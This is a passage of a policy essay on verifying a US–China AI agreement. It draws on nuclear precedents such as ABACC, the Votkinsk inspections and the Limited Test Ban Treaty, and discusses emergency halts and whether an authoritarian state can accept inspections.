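ABACC's timetable would be far too slow for AI. More than six years passed between the presidents' first joint declaration, in 1985, and the agency's first inspections. At the sixfold annual rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 47,000 in six years. It fell by about 59 per cent in the six months between the Beijing and Shenzhen summits, while the two governments agreed on a channel but did not set its terms.

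Negotiators can work faster when leaders want a result. In July 1963 they finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks, partly because it needed no inspectors. An AI treaty does need them, so the slow work of building sensors and training staff has to start before there is a treaty. Once there is one, limits that it lowers on a schedule would not have to wait for new negotiations.

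None of this would be enough if automated research compressed several years of progress into a few months. The parties should use the notification stage to agree on an emergency measure, such as a mutual halt of a few weeks that starts when both leaders confirm it over the hotline. They could verify the halt only crudely, mostly by monitoring power use at the largest sites, but a short halt would give either side less time to benefit from cheating.

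### Can an authoritarian state share checks?

Americans and Chinese each tend to regard the other country as the problem, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026). A serious argument for the American view is that a party that allows no independent court or press at home has no practice in obeying a body it doesn't control, and its citizens can't safely tell inspectors what they know.

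The Soviet Union nevertheless accepted intrusive inspection. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. The arrangement outlasted the Soviet Union, ending in 2001 when the treaty's inspection period ran out. Mikhail Gorbachev was already opening the country up, so this is weaker evidence that a government tightening its control would accept inspection. The experience of Argentina and Brazil is evidence against it. Their military governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, but mutual inspection came only under elected presidents.

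The best reply is that reciprocal checks require less of China than the objection assumes. Beijing would have to let foreigners count chips and watch certain sites, and accept that if it stopped, its rival would be released from the limits. It would not have to create independent courts. An agreement with China should rely on those physical checks and give little weight to interviews with Chinese staff.

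The United States may be as difficult a partner. It left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 although inspectors had found Iran in compliance, and Kratsios has rejected "a globalist scheme of control" over AI. His objection would be a good one against an authority like the one Baruch proposed, but it is much weaker against a body like ABACC, which borrows most of its inspectors from the two countries it inspects and can't punish either.
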